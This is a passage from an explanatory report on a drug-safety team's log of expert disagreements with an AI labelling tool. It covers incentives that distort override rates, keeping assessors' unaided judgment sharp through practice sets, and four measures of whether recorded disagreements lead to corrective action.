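The two sides differ less than the titles suggest, since Macrae grants that analysing a database can offer some insight. The Washington collision also complicates his favourable picture of aviation, because looking at reports one by one was part of the problem there. The case for collecting everything is stronger for a team with an AI tool than for a hospital, because software records every answer with almost no extra work. Those records include agreements, so the team can calculate rates that voluntary reports can't provide. The team should still ration the time people spend writing and investigating.

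### Incentives that corrupt the log

If the company appraised assessors by how often they agree with the AI, it would reward copying the AI over more accurate independent work. An assessor who copied the AI's label on all 4,000 of the month's reports would score 100% and make about 189 errors. Experts working unaided agree with the AI on 95% of reports and make about 91 errors.

A target for a low override rate has the same flaw, and anyone can meet it by clicking "accept". The rate may also fall for good reasons. Singh and colleagues want overrides to become rarer as the AI's recommendations come to reflect the experts' judgment, not because experts comply more often. Managers can therefore watch the rate, as long as nobody's bonus depends on it.

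If the invented team's experts stopped changing "non-serious" to "serious" for fear of blame, each month the team would avoid nine false alarms but miss 51 serious reports. Yet blaming people for overrides that prove wrong is harder to resist, because each case looks like a plain mistake.

The radiologists' draft contains a possible incentive of this kind, despite its emphasis on avoiding blame. The lead for each AI tool would report significant errors by radiologists who overruled the AI, but would report the AI's own significant errors as errors of the tool. A radiologist could conclude that wrongly agreeing with the AI is safer than wrongly overruling it. The college could remove this asymmetry by asking for both kinds of error in the same anonymous form.

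Argyris described how people who expect unfair treatment from an information system withhold information or alter it before sending it upwards. A company can still assess how well its staff work by checking whether they recorded their own answer first and gave an understandable reason, and by having the labels they accepted and rejected reviewed in the same random sample. In the bail study, better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the override rate alone is a poor guide to how well someone works.

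### Keeping experts able to disagree

An assessor who reads the AI's label before every report gets less practice in forming a judgment, and gets none on routine reports if the AI closes them on its own. Over time, assessors may lose the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. They would then disagree with it less often, which would look like an improvement in the AI.

This is a plausible risk for drug-safety assessors, but the 2025 and 2026 medical trials described earlier don't show how fast it would happen, because none of them measured whether months of using an AI had weakened physicians' unaided judgment.

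Unaided practice is worth having anyway because it takes little extra effort. The radiologists' draft advises forming an impression of the images before looking at the AI's output. In the invented team, experts already judge a random 10% of reports unaided, which gives each of the four assessors about 100 a month.

That sample includes too few rare problems. A type of report that arrives ten times a month will appear in it about once a month, so each assessor would handle one without the AI roughly every four months. The team can add a monthly practice set of ten closed reports, chosen from unusual adjudicated cases, and show the verdict after each answer. The set takes each assessor an hour. It makes sense for new assessors to work without the AI for their first few months, since they haven't yet learned the skill that their colleagues might lose.

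The practice set can also reveal a decline in accuracy. Four assessors give 240 answers in six months. If 85% are right in one half-year and 75% in the next, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the two sets were equally hard and the fall isn't all due to one person.

### Measuring the loop

Four measures show whether findings lead to changes.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
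|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements with a known outcome | Cases with a verdict or a later fact that settles them, divided by all disagreements | The team may follow up only cases where the expert said "serious" |
| Days from record to completed action | Median for finished actions, with the number and age of open ones | Leaving out open actions hides the slowest |
| Recurrence after a fix | Repeats of the fault, divided by the cases in which it could have occurred | Few cases of that type may have arrived |
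| Share of reporters who got a reply | People who received the verdict or a substantive update within 30 days, divided by people who recorded a disagreement | Automatic acknowledgements count for nothing |

The team should calculate the first measure separately for each direction of disagreement. The second measure can mislead if it covers only finished actions. If nine of 12 actions took about 30 days and the other three are still open after 150, the median for finished actions is about 30 days, but that leaves out the three that nobody has managed to finish, which are probably the most important.

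The number of disagreements recorded is not on the list, because it can fall when there are fewer disagreements or when people stop reporting them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports from charter operators that year, fewer than the year before. The foundation took the drop as a sign of effective safety work, but promised to check that "reporting fatigue" wasn't the cause.

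Recurrence is the hardest of the four to measure and the most informative. In the hip-replacement case, the team sends the overdue report in October, withdraws the 2019 instruction and brings in version 5 of its procedure on 2 November, 47 days after it received the report of the case. The new version states that a longer hospital stay counts. The team adds the case to its training material and rechecks older reports about inpatients under its CAPA procedure. The expert who recorded the disagreement received an update within 30 days and now gets a second reply explaining that the instruction was wrong.

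In early February, at the log owner's request, a reader who doesn't know how anyone labelled the reports checks all those since 2 November about patients who were already in hospital. A longer stay was the only ground for seriousness in 36 of them, and assessors missed two of those, compared with seven of 11 in September. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for the new miss rate and 35% to 85% for the old one. The team noticed September's misses because there were so many, so the rate might have fallen somewhat anyway, but probably not this much.

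The reader also checks whether assessors now call too many reports serious. Among 80 reports about inpatients who went home on time and met no other criterion for seriousness, assessors wrongly called four serious. That error rate is acceptable given the serious reports they now catch.

Both missed reports went to the same assessor, who had joined in December and had never seen the training case. The team had shown the case to everyone on staff in November and then filed it. The log owner adds it to the induction programme and schedules another check for May.
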